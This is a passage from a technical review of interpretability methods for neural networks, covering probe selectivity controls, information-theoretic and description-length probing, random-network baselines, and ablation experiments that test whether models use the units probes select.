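A high score on random tags shows that a probe could have memorised the real tags, but doesn't show that it did. Maximising selectivity alone is also a poor way to choose a probe. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on real labels and 93.0% on random ones, for a selectivity of −0.7. The simpler bilinear probe had a selectivity of 6.6 but scored only 89.0% on the real task. Hewitt and Liang accepted that the simpler probe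 might be unable to extract some syntactic information.

### Random labels for single examples

The control works only if the same words appear in both the training and test data. Barez and colleagues describe it more loosely, as assigning random labels to inputs. If each input gets its own random label and no input appears in both sets, even a probe with unlimited memory will score at chance on the test.

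Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) used this looser version in *Cosine Misleads*. They probed a vision-language model for its answers to multiple-choice questions about images. For the control, they assigned each question a random letter from A to D and retrained the probe with five-fold cross-validation, so each question was scored by a probe that had not seen it in training. They report a selectivity above 25 points for the state from which the model produces its answer, and take this as evidence that the score is not due to the probe's capacity. But the expected control score is 25% for any probe, so this selectivity is roughly the accuracy minus chance. The original probe's held-out score already rules out pure memorisation of questions.

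Such a control can still show whether a probe is reading only position. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses small models trained on symbol sequences, where the correct label changes from position to position. Its control moves whole series of labels from one sequence to another, which keeps the labels' relation to position but removes their relation to the particular sequence. On a bracket-matching task, the control probes scored about 24%, which is what position alone would allow, while the real probes scored 100%. The real probes were therefore using more than position.

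### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that a probe should be weak. They argued that probing is an attempt to estimate how much information a representation $R$ carries about a property $T$, and that the natural measure is the mutual information

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

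Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the representation, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards, both in bits. A probe $q$ gives an estimate of the second term through its average log loss, $H_q(T \mid R)$. Even the best possible probe cannot bring this loss below the true remaining uncertainty, so

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

The better the probe, the closer its estimate of the information comes to the true value. A deliberately weak probe would only underestimate it. On this view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and the representation encoding it.

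Pimentel and colleagues also objected to the design of the control task. Giving each word a single tag removes the ambiguity of real language, in which "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best solution to the task is a lookup table that returns the tag each word had in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising. They saw no reason to penalise memorising, since people also learn words that way.

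A model computes its vectors from the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about the sentence's grammar than the original text does. If every sentence produces different vectors, no information is lost either, and the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the text. A perfect probe would then reveal something about the language but nothing about the model.

The consequence is worse for sparse probes because, by the same reasoning, a single unit whose activation differed even slightly on every input would carry all the information in the input. The sentiment neuron would then have no more mutual information with sentiment than any other such unit. It differs from the others in that a simple threshold is enough to read sentiment from it, so the difference is in how easily the information can be extracted. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that simple probes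 may be useful for this reason and urge researchers to define ease of extraction more rigorously.

One study used vectors that ignore context as a control, instead of random tags. It compared a multilingual version of BERT, an early transformer language model, with fastText, which gives each word the same vector wherever it appears. Across 11 languages, BERT gave the higher estimate of information about part-of-speech tags in only five, and in English the gain was 0.16 bits out of 3.61. In the other six, the estimated gain was slightly negative. A true negative gain is impossible in theory, because BERT's vectors also determine which word is present. The estimates were negative because the probes, although large and carefully tuned, could not extract everything. So in practice, even the information-theoretic estimate depends on how easily a probe can extract the information.

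This comparison with fastText measures how much more a probe can predict from the word in context than from the word alone. That is a narrower question than the one selectivity addresses, but often a more useful one for a property that mostly depends on individual words. The objection to penalising memorisation is weaker, because Hewitt and Liang were concerned with whether the probe or the model had done the memorising.

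### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offered a way to measure the effort as well as the accuracy. Suppose that two people have the model's vectors and only one has the labels. She wants to send the labels to the other in as few bits as possible. She could send a trained probe, followed by whatever the other person needs to recover the labels from its predictions:

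$$\text{description length} = \text{bits for the probe} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i).$$

The sum is small if the probe assigns high probability to the correct label $y_i$ given the vector $x_i$. A probe that has memorised thousands of arbitrary tags can also make the sum small, but sending that probe takes many bits.

Voita and Titov calculated the description length in two ways. The variational code includes the bits needed to send the probe's weights, and uses fewer bits for weights that need little precision. The online code avoids sending the weights. The sender and receiver train identical probes on the first 0.1% of the labels, use them to encode and decode the next batch, then train new probes on all the labels sent so far, and repeat this until every label has been sent. If a probe learns the property from few examples, the later batches take few bits.

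They applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's task, using a probe with two hidden layers. The variational results, in thousands of bits, appear below with the accuracies of the ordinary probe:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

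In layer 1, the probe's accuracies on the real and random tags differed by less than six points, but the random tags took more than five times as many bits to describe. In layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags, so its selectivity was negative, but the real tags still had the shorter description. The online code gave similar results. Voita and Titov repeated the analysis with ten probe settings and found that the description lengths changed much less than the accuracies.

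Measuring description length largely removes the need to tune a probe's size by hand, which was a weakness of selectivity. It does not settle which layer represents parts of speech better, because layer 1 has the shorter description of the real tags, while layer 2 has the larger ratio of random-tag to real-tag description length. Description length also measures how easily one family of probes can extract a property, and different properties may be easy for the model's later layers to extract.

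### Baselines from untrained networks

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe could learn a control task. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested this by running the random-tag control on the small transformer GPT-2 and on a copy with randomly reset parameters. If the score depended only on the probe, it should have been the same for both models.

They used a linear probe, a probe with hidden layers, and a method of their own that has no separate classifier. In this method, they add a trainable prefix to the input and have GPT-2 itself produce the tag. The accuracies, in per cent, were these:

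| Method | Trained, real tags | Trained, random tags | Reset, real tags | Reset, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Trainable prefix | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |

All three methods did worse on the random tags when GPT-2 was untrained. Accuracy on a control task therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, because training can make it easier to tell which word a vector stands for. The methods also ranked differently under the two kinds of control. The prefix had the worst selectivity on the trained model, at 19.80 points against 40.81 for the linear probe. But it did best on the reset-network control, because it learned the least about real parts of speech there, barely beating the 12.58% accuracy of always guessing the most common tag.

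Hewitt and Liang had relied on the same dependence when they suggested that word identity was easier to read from ELMo's first layer. The finding therefore weakens their description of the control more than their use of it. But it means that two models can differ in selectivity because they represent words differently, even if they represent the property equally well.

An untrained baseline's accuracy depends on which parts of the network remain trained. The linear probe on the reset GPT-2 reached 38.84%. Hewitt and Liang's untrained baseline reached 96.3%, nearly matching ELMo's second layer, because they had put an untrained recurrent layer on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. The models and datasets also differ, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. Comparing a trained model with a baseline that keeps the word vectors mostly shows what the layers above them add, while comparing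 it with one that resets everything shows what training adds as a whole. Selectivity helped to interpret Hewitt and Liang's baseline, since it was only 20.6 points for the untrained layer and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer.

### A test against random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scans with then-standard methods. The analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures. It tested so many small regions that some matched by chance, and the researchers had deliberately not corrected for this.

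In the first example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a BERT model with entirely random weights processed 300 film reviews. Several combinations of its activations correlated with the reviews' sentiment at the usual 5% significance level, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance. A standard correction for multiple comparisons would remove the weak correlations. The paper also cites studies in which other methods gave plausible results on random networks, including sparse autoencoders that found apparently interpretable features.

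The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis again on $B$ randomised networks. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score on the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, and $T_b$ is the score on random network $b$, then

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}[T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}]}{B + 1}.$$

The sum counts the random networks that do at least as well as the trained one. A small $\hat{p}$ means that few do. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are enough to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

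On 1,000 reviews, linear probes for sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin on every layer of the trained BERT, but their advantage over probes on 100 versions with random weights was not statistically significant in any layer. That advantage grew in the later layers, so a larger sample might have shown a significant difference. Probes do well on a random network because it still gives different words different vectors, and the probe itself can learn which vectors go with praise.

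For part-of-speech tags, only the middle layers remained significantly above the random networks. The other layers may still contain information about the tags, since much of it is available from the words themselves and the test measures only the increase over that.

In a third experiment, linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The control models kept the trained token vectors but had random weights everywhere else. Probes on the token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Probes on the output of the random layers explained about 38%, and probes on the trained model's final layers did clearly better than either. The trained layers therefore add to the geographic information already in the token vectors, but comparing the probes only with guessing would have greatly exaggerated how much.

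Passing this test doesn't make an explanation unique. The paper gives an example in which two units, $A$ and $B$, both copy a yes-or-no input, and the output is "yes" if either unit is. The model reproduces the behaviour perfectly with only $A$ or only $B$ working. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't settle which one to pick, because they are the same size. When the input is "no", setting either unit to "yes" changes the output, which shows that both are connected to it.

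### The search over units

A probe on one unit fits only a weight and an offset, so it may seem to have too little capacity for any of this to matter. Its freedom lies in the choice of unit. The same is true of a probe with nine units. There are so many ways to choose 9 units from 348,160 that specifying one of them takes

$$\log_2 \binom{348{,}160}{9} \approx 147 \text{ bits}.$$

Sending nine weights and an offset at 8 bits each would take only 80.

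Suppose that the researcher has 200 training examples, half of them positive. Sending the labels directly takes about 200 bits. Specifying the probe's units first takes about 147 bits, so it shortens the message only if the probe then saves more than that on the labels. Even if the weights took no bits to send, the probe would have to classify nearly 96% of the training examples correctly. With 2,000 examples, about 66% is enough.

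One can also calculate how well the search would do on pure noise. Give each of $n$ examples a random label, with both labels equally likely, and let each of $D$ units predict "yes" whenever its activation is above a cut-off fixed in advance. Any one unit will be right about half the time, with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. The researcher keeps the best unit, and may also use a unit in reverse, so the search covers $2D$ predictors. A standard bound on the largest of many such quantities gives

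$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best training accuracy}] \le \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2D)}{2n}}.$$

For 348,160 units, the bound is 68% at $n = 200$ and 56% at $n = 2{,}000$. It holds no matter how the units are correlated. If they were independent, the best unit would average about 67% at $n = 200$, so the bound would be close. Correlated units would usually score lower, because there are effectively fewer to try. Choosing the cut-offs to fit the labels would raise the score.

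The effect is much larger with several units. If the units were independent, a researcher could pick the nine that best predict random labels on 200 examples, take a majority vote, and get over 80% of those training labels right.

Testing on fresh examples reveals this, because the same nine units would be right only half the time on new random labels. A held-out test set therefore corrects the accuracy, but it doesn't show that the search picked the right units. If many units carry a real property, almost any selection will do well on fresh examples, and the search's choice among them may have depended on the training sample. One check is to repeat the search on different samples of the data and see whether it returns the same units. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting this kind of variability for interpretability findings in general.

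The control has to include the search for units too. If a researcher selects nine units using the real labels and then trains a control probe on those nine, the selectivity will look better than it should, because nobody searched for units that suit the control labels. A fair control starts again from all the units. For example, Gurnee and colleagues kept only the 1,024 neurons with the largest difference in means before training any probe, in layers that could have more than 10,000. That step uses the labels, so a control would have to repeat it with the control labels, along with any choice of the best layer or the best $k$. In the calculation above, $D$ would be the number of neurons before this filtering.

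The control labels must also be tied to something that recurs in the data. For a property of single words, one can give each word type a random tag. For the sentiment of film reviews, one could give each film a random label that all its reviews share. If the search then found units that predicted the labels of new reviews of those films, the units would probably be responding to the film's title, cast or subject. Shuffling the labels of individual reviews would test only how well the search fits noise, and that fit would show only in the training score.

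Neither kind of control shows whether the selected units are better than others. That requires a comparison with random sets of the same size, which Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) made in *NeuroActiSep*. They looked for neurons that predict, before a language model starts to answer, whether its answer will be false. They ranked neurons on one collection of factual prompts, then used the selected neurons to train classifiers on two other question sets, whose labels played no part in the selection. The classifiers did about as well as ones with the same number of inputs from the residual stream. But large random sets of neurons were also competitive, so many other neurons carried the signal too. Selection helped mainly when the sets were very small.

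### Selectivity and use

A sparse probe could pass all of these controls and still read units that have no effect on the model's output. Selectivity depends only on activations and labels, so a probe on a single layer would have the same selectivity even if someone set all the outgoing weights of the selected units to zero.

The comparison with untrained networks has the same limit. It can show that training made a property easier to decode, but not that the model relies on the units the probe selected. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the general error as a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim, and gives the example of treating linear decodability as evidence that a network computes a concept. Zhang and colleagues note that their probes do not measure what later layers use, so they also corrupted the model's internal states and measured how its answers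 changed.

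## Switching off or shifting the selected units

To find out whether a model uses the units a probe selected, a researcher has to change those units' activations while the model runs and see what happens to the output. The result depends partly on the replacement value, because later layers use it in their computations.

### What to put in a unit's place

These are the usual ways to replace $a_j(x)$, the activation of unit $j$ on input $x$. Researchers also use most of them to study whole circuits, by replacing everything outside the circuit.

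| Method | New activation |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | The unit's average over a reference set of inputs |
| Resample ablation | The unit's activation on another input, drawn at random |
| Counterfactual ablation | The unit's activation on a matched input with a different value of the property |
| Shift toward another class | $a_j(x) + \alpha d_j$, where $d_j$ is the difference between the unit's averages in the two classes |

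Suppose a property $z$ equals +1 or −1 equally often, a unit's activation is $10 + z$, and the model answers "+1" if the activation is above 10 and "−1" otherwise. Zero and mean ablation make the model answer "−1" every time, so it is right on half the inputs. Resampling also gives 50% accuracy, because half of the randomly drawn inputs have the same $z$ as the original. Counterfactual ablation and a shift with $\alpha = 1$ give 0% accuracy, because both replace the right signal with the wrong one instead of removing it.

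Suppose a later neuron, unrelated to $z$, activates only if it receives about 10 from this unit. Zeroing the unit also stops that neuron from activating, but the other methods do not. A researcher who used only zero ablation might attribute all the damage to the loss of $z$.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value because there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. Zero is often close to an MLP neuron's inactive state, but an entry of the residual stream may never be near zero. The mean can be unnatural too, as in the example, where the unit is always at 9 or 11 and never at its mean of 10. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes using the unit's most common value instead. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses the constant that gives the model the lowest loss, so that the remaining damage is not due to a badly chosen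 constant. Resampling uses only values that the unit takes, but puts them into the computation for a different input.

No ablation method reliably does the least damage. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that zeroing units in image networks did less damage than setting them to their means. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) could not reproduce this in general. In its experiments, the better choice depended on the activation function, the regularisation used in training and the order of ablation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation so aggressive that a reduced model had to keep more of its components to perform well.

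Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these methods on a common scale. They take two matched inputs that differ only in the property, on which a unit has activations $a$ and $\tilde a$. If $m$ is the midpoint and $\Delta = \tilde a - a$, then replacing $a$ with a value $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 puts it at the midpoint, and −1 gives it the activation from the opposite class. In the example above, zeroing the unit is a dose of −10 when $z = +1$ and +10 when $z = -1$. This makes the signal, measured from the midpoint, ten times as strong on every input, but it has the wrong sign on half of them. Mean ablation is close to neutral on average, but pairs with a small $\Delta$ can still receive a large dose.

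### Why an unchanged output is ambiguous

If ablating a unit has no effect, the model may not use it, another unit may carry the same signal, or later parts of the model may make up for the loss.

The best-studied example of such compensation involves attention heads in GPT-2. The model has to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. Three heads help to write the correct name, "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changed the model's margin in favour of the correct name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight other heads compensated. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

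Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the intact model, with the same activation, the same gradient and no effect when ablated alone. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once with the main components present and once with them removed, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows. This method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the intact model.

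Single neurons can also compensate for an ablated component. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) ablated one attention head just before the final MLP layer of a small Pythia model by resampling its output. On many tokens, the neuron that compensated most had pushed against the model's prediction before the ablation and pushed less afterwards.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that most compensation works this way and requires no backup to switch on. Suppose unit $A$ contributes 4 to the correct answer, and a later neuron takes $A$ as input and always contributes half as much with the opposite sign, in this case −2. The net contribution is 2. Removing $A$ also removes the −2, so the output falls by 2 instead of 4. The smaller drop looks like repair, but the later neuron follows the same rule before and after the removal.

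They tested this on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. After finding one or two neurons in each model that strongly affected the verdict, they varied the dose to those neurons and measured the contribution of later neurons and other directions. A unit's contribution should stay flat and then jump if the unit switches on in an emergency, but change in a straight line if it always opposes the signal. Of 81 directions, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these opposed the main signal. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½ well, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. The team had selected directions that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the proportion opposing the signal may differ for other neurons.

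On the GPT-2 task, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the same rule. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that the rule does not cover every case. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the researchers removed, one at a time, ten heads that retrieve information from the prompt. Opposition from suppressing heads almost disappeared, as Ahmad and colleagues would predict, but the response of backup heads grew. When the researchers cut only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads, the suppressing heads still responded and the backup heads did not. The two responses therefore seem to depend on different pathways.

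If a later neuron always subtracts half of a probed unit's signal, ablation correctly measures the unit's net effect in the intact model. But if a backup takes over when the unit is ablated, ablation can show no effect even though the unit normally produces the whole effect.

### Why a changed output is ambiguous, and the controls

Switching off a neuron can lower performance just by disturbing the model in general. Zeroing neuron $j$, which has activation $a_j$, changes the residual stream by a vector of length $|a_j|$ times the length of the neuron's outgoing weight vector. Zeroing a neuron with a large activation or large outgoing weights can therefore lower performance whatever the neuron represents. Later layers may also receive combinations of activations that never occurred in training.

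The basic control is to ablate many random sets with the same number of units from the same layer. Ideally, ablating these sets should also move the residual stream about as far as ablating the selected set does. Gong and colleagues used a stricter control, searching 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the original three in damage to the task, disturbance of the output and depth. Removing these sets did not reveal the backup heads, which ranked slightly below other heads on average. The method's results therefore depended on which heads were removed, not merely on the amount of damage.

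A second control uses units that the probe left out but that correlate strongly with the selected ones. The researcher ablates each group separately and then both together. If ablating the selected units does damage but ablating the correlated units does not, localization becomes more plausible. If ablating either group does similar damage, the selected units are no more important than the correlated ones. If only ablating both does damage, the groups probably carry redundant copies of the same information.

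Finally, the experiment has to measure whether anything other than the target property changed. A unit for grammatical gender, for example, should affect a word's gender but not its meaning. A single overall score can hide a specific effect as easily as general damage, as an early dispute about image networks showed.

### Selective units in image networks

In 2018, years before most of the language-model work, Morcos and colleagues asked whether units that respond mainly to one class of image matter more to a network. They measured each unit's class selectivity, which is unrelated to the selectivity of a probe:

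$$\frac{\mu_{\text{max}} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\text{max}} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}.$$

Here $\mu_{\text{max}}$ is the unit's average activation on its preferred class, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average activation on all the others. A value of 1 means the unit activates for only one class.

They then zeroed units one at a time. In a small network that recognised handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's class selectivity and the damage from zeroing it was 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so zeroing less selective units tended to do more damage. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers. Ranking units by how much information they carried about the class gave similar results. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units might be misleading,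 and that such units might even harm the network's performance.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. They studied AlexNet, an early image network, trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50%. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10%. Removing a more selective unit tended to cause a larger drop in the class it affected most.

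Reporting the worst of 365 classes exaggerates small effects, because some class will always do badly by chance. But chance can't plausibly explain a drop of 50%, and in the examples the damaged classes matched what the unit responded to. Zhou and colleagues also removed units one after another, each time picking the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five lowered that class's accuracy by about 28% on average, while removing random units changed almost nothing. This comparison somewhat favours the chosen units, because the random ones weren't selected for their effect.

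*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) attributes the conflicting results partly to researchers relying on single-unit ablation. It cites a study in which selective units seemed unimportant when researchers removed them one at a time but useful when they removed many together, which suggests redundancy.

In *Much Easier Said Than Done* (2022), Hayne, Suresh and colleagues compared probes and ablation in four image networks. For each class and layer, they sorted the units into a four-by-four grid by how much more strongly each unit responded to the target class than to others, and by how active it was overall. Each cell held the same number of units. They trained a linear probe on each cell's units, then set those units to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

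Probes did best on units that responded either much more or much less to the target class than to others. Zeroing units did the most damage in the cell that was both most selective for the class and most active. In one layer of AlexNet, zeroing that cell pushed "bookcase" down nearly 300 places. Probes could also decode the target from units that responded mainly to other classes, but zeroing those units had no effect.

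Zero ablation itself may explain part of this mismatch. A unit that goes quiet on pictures of bookcases is already near zero there, so zeroing it changes little. Yet the network could still be using its silence as evidence. To test this, one would have to give the unit the activation it has on other classes. Similarly, zeroing very active units disturbs the network more, so activity would predict damage to some extent even if the units' roles were the same. (Hayne and colleagues also list the re-analysis of the sentiment neuron as an ablation with negligible effect, but Donnelly and Roegiest removed that unit only from the outside classifier.)

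### Rankings, classifiers and grammatical properties

Antverg and Belinkov (2021) tested both whether a probe ranks a language model's units well and whether the model uses the units the probe ranks highly. They worked mainly with multilingual BERT, in nine languages and on 13 grammatical properties such as tense, gender and number. They examined layers 2, 7 and 12, which gave 156 combinations of language, property and layer. The units were the 768 entries of each layer's output, not MLP neurons.

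Antverg and Belinkov compared three rankings:

- The linear ranking trains a linear probe on all the units and orders them by the average absolute size of their weights.
- The Gaussian ranking trains a classifier that assumes every unit is normally distributed, then repeatedly adds the unit that most improves it.
- The third ranking uses only the differences between class averages, with no probe.

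Earlier studies had judged a ranking by the accuracy of the classifier that produced it. Antverg and Belinkov instead tested both the linear and the Gaussian classifier on up to 150 units chosen by each of the three rankings, by the same rankings reversed, and by a random ranking. In almost half of the 156 settings, all three rankings beat the random one, which beat all three reversed rankings, as one would hope.

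In the remaining settings, the choice of classifier could matter more than the choice of units. In some, the Gaussian classifier did better with random units, or even a reversed ranking, than the linear classifier did with its own best units. This happened in most part-of-speech settings. The Gaussian classifier had lower selectivity throughout once it used enough units, so its advantage probably came from memorising the tags of particular words. In other settings, the linear classifier beat the Gaussian classifier even with bad rankings. The Gaussian classifier could not model units that were not normally distributed, and its accuracy sometimes fell below that of always guessing the most common label.

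The linear classifier also did better with small sets from the Gaussian ranking than with small sets from its own, although its own ranking was better for large sets. The ranking by class averages was usable but generally worse than the other two.

Antverg and Belinkov ran their ablation experiments in English, Spanish and French. They changed the selected units in the representation of every word with the property, ran the remaining layers, and checked whether the model still produced the original word. Whichever ranking they followed, they could zero about 400 of the 768 units in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in the later layers, with no effect on the output. When they zeroed 600 to 700, the model mostly produced meaningless punctuation. As they zeroed more units, the output went from unaffected to generally damaged, with no intermediate stage of gender or tense errors.

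They then shifted the units toward another class, moving the highest-ranked unit by eight times the difference between the class averages and lower-ranked units by less. To see whether only the target property had changed, they counted predictions with the right lemma (the dictionary form of the word) but the wrong grammatical value. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 units this way produced errors on 49% of words, and 37% of all predictions had the right lemma but the wrong gender. When they zeroed the same units instead, the figures were 1% and 0%.

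The table shows results for layer 2 of multilingual BERT, at the point where shifting more units stopped helping. Each cell gives the percentage of predictions with the right lemma and the wrong value, followed by the number of units shifted.

| Property | Linear ranking | Gaussian ranking | Class averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| Spanish number | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
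| Spanish gender | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| French gender | 17% (80) | 17% (80) | 22% (60) |
| English number | 4% (70) | 2% (60) | 6% (90) |

Ranking units by class averages, which had done worst with probes, usually had the largest effect with the fewest units. Antverg and Belinkov concluded that this ranking was better at finding units the model uses. But changing those units also caused more errors of other kinds, so they were less specific to the property. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, the class-average ranking had no clear advantage over the linear ranking. For English tense in layer 7, the linear ranking reached 34% and the class-average ranking only 9%.

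The size of the shift could explain part of the advantage more simply. The shift moves each unit in proportion to the difference between its class averages, and the ranking selects the units with the largest differences. When the property has two values, the ranking therefore produces the largest total shift for a given number of units. Reversed rankings had no effect on the output, which could also be because their units hardly moved. Comparing the rankings at equal total shift would separate the importance of the units from the size of the shift.

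Redundancy can explain why shifting the units flips the gender when zeroing them does not. Suppose 400 units carry gender equally, and each contributes ½ toward the correct one, for a total of 200. Setting 50 of them to a neutral value leaves 175, so the model still gets the gender right. Each unit's contribution differs by 1 between the two classes, so shifting those 50 units by eight class differences subtracts 400 and leaves −200, which flips the gender. The shift shows that later layers use the gender information in these units, but the model could get the gender right without them. An eightfold shift may also push units well outside their usual range, unless their activations vary much more within each class than between the two.

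The researchers also did not mask the word the model had to produce, so it was available in the input. Masking the words would make the task harder and might reveal less redundancy.

### The French neuron

Decoding and ablation agreed on the context neurons that Gurnee and colleagues studied. The team suspected that properties of a whole passage, such as its language, might be important enough for a model to have neurons dedicated to them. They averaged each neuron's activation over passages from the European Parliament's proceedings, computer code and other collections, and trained one-neuron probes on the averages. They then recorded the best neurons' activations on every token, which ruled out the possibility, for example, that a supposed French neuron responded only to French nouns.

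Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for French, code written in Go and US patent documents, among others. These neurons didn't match human categories perfectly, as many of the code neurons stayed inactive inside comments and the French neuron also activated on French names in text written in other languages. The team thought each neuron probably responded to only one feature, but stressed that this is extremely hard to prove because a neuron might also respond to something too rare to appear in a sample.

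Zeroing raised the loss on French text by 8% in the model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in the one with 6.9 billion. These rises are easier to judge as changes in probability. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. If the small model's loss on French were 3, an 8% rise would lower that probability by about a fifth on a typical token. If the large model's loss were 2, a 0.2% rise would lower it by about 0.4%.

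The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons, and the effect was 40 times smaller. Two neurons are too few to establish a trend, but the figures fit the idea that a larger model spreads the same work over more neurons. The splitting of general neurons into more specific ones would also shrink each neuron's effect, but Gurnee and colleagues found signs of it for only some features. Programming languages and facts about people were easier to predict from a few neurons in larger models, while parts of speech were about as easy to predict as in smaller ones.

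Even a 0.2% rise is evidence that the model's output depends on the neuron when it processes French, but not that the model's ability to process French is located there. The effect could be small because the neuron has a minor role, because other neurons carry the same information, or because later layers compensate. Zeroing groups of French neurons together would help distinguish these explanations.

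If zeroing a French neuron raises the model's loss on French but barely changes it on other languages, the second result adds little to what the activations already showed. A neuron that activates only on French is already near zero on other languages, so zeroing it there changes almost nothing. A more informative test would be to set the neuron to its usual French value while the model processes English or Spanish, and check whether the model starts to predict French words.

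### Ablation in recent models

The largest recent test covers six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Every problem had a slightly altered version with a different correct answer. To choose neurons, the team calculated

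$$\text{score}_j = (a_j - \tilde a_j)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_j},$$

where $a_j$ and $\tilde a_j$ are the neuron's activations on the two versions and $L$ is the model's preference for the correct answer. A ranking by class averages uses something like the first factor alone. The second measures how sensitive the answer is to the neuron, which a probe never sees.

They took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, replaced their activations with those from the altered problem, and tested the model on a different task. The average drops in accuracy, in per cent, were these:

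| Source of the ablated neurons | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All domains | 25.9 | 2.5 |

This design addresses several of the problems above. Testing on a different task makes it unlikely that the selected neurons only fit the examples used to choose them. The tasks in other domains show that the damage was not general, and setting the neurons to zero or to their mean gave similar results. But 0.1% of even the largest Pythia model would be over 500 neurons, so the experiment reveals little about any single one. And because the selection used the model's gradients, the results do not show that a sparse probe would have picked the same neurons.

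Ahmad and colleagues provide evidence for much smaller sets. They first noticed their main neurons because true and false statements separated most sharply there, which is close to what a sparse probe looks for. They then gave each neuron the activation it had on the matching statement of the opposite class, and measured the model's average margin in favour of the correct verdict, added over true and false statements:

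| Model | Neurons changed | Margin before | Margin after | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6% |

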